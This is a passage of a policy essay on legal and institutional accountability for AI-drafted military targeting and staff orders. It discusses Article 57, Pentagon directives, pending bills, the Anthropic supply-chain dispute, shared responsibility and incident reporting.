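A stricter view is that a good average is not enough, because Article 57 applies to each attack. If a system is right about 90 per cent of targets, a list of 1,000 contains about 100 mistakes, and the average doesn't help anyone find them. Kahn and colleagues cite the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, among others, for the warning that officers could become passive recipients of the software's output. On this view, the commander or someone she relies on has to examine the evidence about the farm itself.

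Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons, whose accidents may injure people without anyone having committed a crime. Applied to AI-drafted orders, this would move much of the burden to the state. The families at the farm could receive compensation without proving what the commander knew. State liability would do less to make her read the next order carefully, but it would give an army that had to pay for its mistakes a reason to buy better software.

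The stricter view seems closer to the text of Article 57, but the article requires only what is "feasible", which depends on the time available. A battery under missile attack can't phone anyone, whereas a staff with three hours can find out how old a photograph is. Because AI drafting saves time, it should make the duty more demanding. If a target file used to take an hour to prepare and now takes a minute, a staff will find it harder to argue that nobody had time to look at a second source. A commander who used the saved time to demand dozens more targets would have caused the shortage of time herself.

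### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

The main American policy on human judgement in the use of force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is about weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises their use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing an opportunity to clear up the directive's ambiguities. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the phrase about human judgement doesn't require manual control. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

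The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that ranks targets or drafts an order is outside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that this exemption rests on a flawed presumption. Policymakers have assumed that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact, although it shapes the options before the human sees them. The memo's proposals for an updated directive are:

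- a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force
- careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting
- logs and readable records of the model's reasoning
- a mandatory legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare"

The review requirement may be feasible even at the pace of the Iran war. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for five minutes at each of three stages would take 250 hours, or about 21 officers on 12-hour shifts, which a major command could provide. Five minutes may not be enough, though. The reasoning records would probably help less than a log of which reports the software used, since a model's explanations can be unreliable.

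Article 57's duties apply whatever tool the staff uses, even without a new directive. The exemption's main effect is that nobody has to test a planning tool under the directive, or record who is responsible for its output, before the staff uses it.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid revision might compress testing or curtail commanders' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not checking plans.

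Other Pentagon documents give officers little encouragement to slow down. In the January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If officers did shift to monitoring, they might have to answer for strikes they had not approved but had failed to stop.

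The department has a clearer rule for its programmers than for its planners. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that classes AI-generated code as unverified input. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, must review it about as rigorously as code a person wrote, and must record which model and version they used. The Army could adopt nearly the same wording for annexes, though it would probably need to specify how much time the reviewer gets.

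### Allied commitments and bills in Congress

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, so it is broader than the directive. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It commits states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't binding, and it places the duty on the state, so an untrained commander who approves a draft has not violated it. There is little evidence yet on which training works.

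Britain's written policy goes further. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires that humans be clearly responsible for AI systems and their outcomes, and that the relevant people appropriately understand the systems' outputs. A British officer who approved a draft she couldn't explain would have trouble meeting that standard, though "appropriately" is open to interpretation. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into duties for defence organisations, which must appoint senior officers for responsible AI. NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021 and kept in their revised 2024 strategy, also call for human responsibility, appropriate judgement and care, and AI that people can understand and trace, but they don't specify what an officer must read before signing.

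Two American bills could cover AI-drafted staff work. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. The covered uses include operational planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An AI-drafted order to seize a river crossing would almost certainly count, and the order's fuel annex might. The Pentagon would have a year to write procedures that identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

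The Senate committee's version is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", along with monitoring data, ways to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House procedures would mainly establish who is responsible for a decision, while the Senate provisions would give that person data and records to check. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand covers support for lethal targeting and would require designated decision-makers who have the practical ability to override the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026).

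None of this was law in early December 2026. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the defence bill. In November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had described the bill's future as uncertain.

### Whether a vendor may set limits

Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Arms Control Association reports that Hegseth had instructed the department in January to make vendors accept any lawful use of their models. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

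Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026).

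For now, a company that insists on limits risks losing the Pentagon's business, and the government keeps the decision about lawful uses. It should also keep responsibility for those uses. A vendor that is not allowed to restrict how officers use its model can hardly be held responsible for the targets they choose, though it can still be held responsible for defects it knew about and concealed.

The government has a good point about unannounced changes, because the test results that a commander relied on might no longer apply if a vendor altered the model. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would protect the commander from unannounced changes, but slow approval could delay a repair.

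Congress may yet impose limits like those Anthropic wanted. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would ban using AI to track or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. A legislature has a better claim than a supplier to set such rules, and its limits would bind every vendor's model.

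### Blame and control

Naming a responsible commander is fair only if she can affect what she answers for. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls it a *moral crumple zone* when blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

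*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying. A captain who validates AI-drafted annexes for three years and then misses an error in one could be in a similar position. She could be held responsible because she signed the annex, even though other people chose the software and cut her section.

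Defenders of the single signature worry about the opposite failure, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If the vendor, the validator, the section chief and the commander each answer for part of an order, each can assume that another has checked it. A commander who knows that she alone will answer to her superior has a strong reason to ask about the fuel before 21:50. She can also refuse to sign more easily than a committee can.

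The US Navy's experience suggests that both sides have a point. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures, and found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made mistakes more likely. The Navy decided to go back to physical throttles. It took an investigation that looked beyond the captain to change the controls on the other ships, because punishing him would not have done so.

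Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, held that people could share responsibility with others without reducing their own. On this view, the commander could remain fully answerable for signing, while the officer who approved the software answered for its testing and her superior answered for the time she was given. This seems better than holding only the signer responsible or having several people sign for the same decision, but it works only if investigators can find out who did what.

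### Responsible-AI officers and incident records

CSET recommends some of the measures needed for this. Operators would train on the limits of decision-support systems, and those involved in lethal operations would pass an examination. Units would renew their certification regularly. Each unit would also have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the services' existing safety officers, who would share information about the tools and report mishaps to higher authority.

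The Pentagon has struggled to staff even a central office for such work. In October 2026, the GAO reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of the ten posts authorised in 2023, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If the Pentagon can't fill those posts, it is unlikely to find a good officer for every brigade. The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

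The responsible-AI officer's job could instead go to someone already on the staff, probably the executive officer, who reads the whole order for internal agreement anyway. That saves a post but adds work at the busiest time of the night. Whoever does the job needs the power to suspend a tool that keeps inventing phase lines, or they could become just another person to blame.

Incident records look more worthwhile. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a programme to report and analyse AI incidents, and the Senate version would include near misses. For staff work, a useful record would keep the model's original draft, the reports it drew on, the changes officers made and the name of whoever checked each part. Investigators of the farm strike could then see whether the model invented the command post or copied it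 from a bad report, and whether anyone had opened that report.

A brigade that reports 30 errors may have worse software than one that reports three, or it may check its drafts more thoroughly, so the totals would need careful interpretation. Officers will also report fewer errors if their reports can end up in a disciplinary file. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, collects their reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives some penalties for those who report their own unintentional mistakes. An army could give similar protection to officers who report errors they corrected before signing, and keep its disciplinary inquiries for orders that cause harm.
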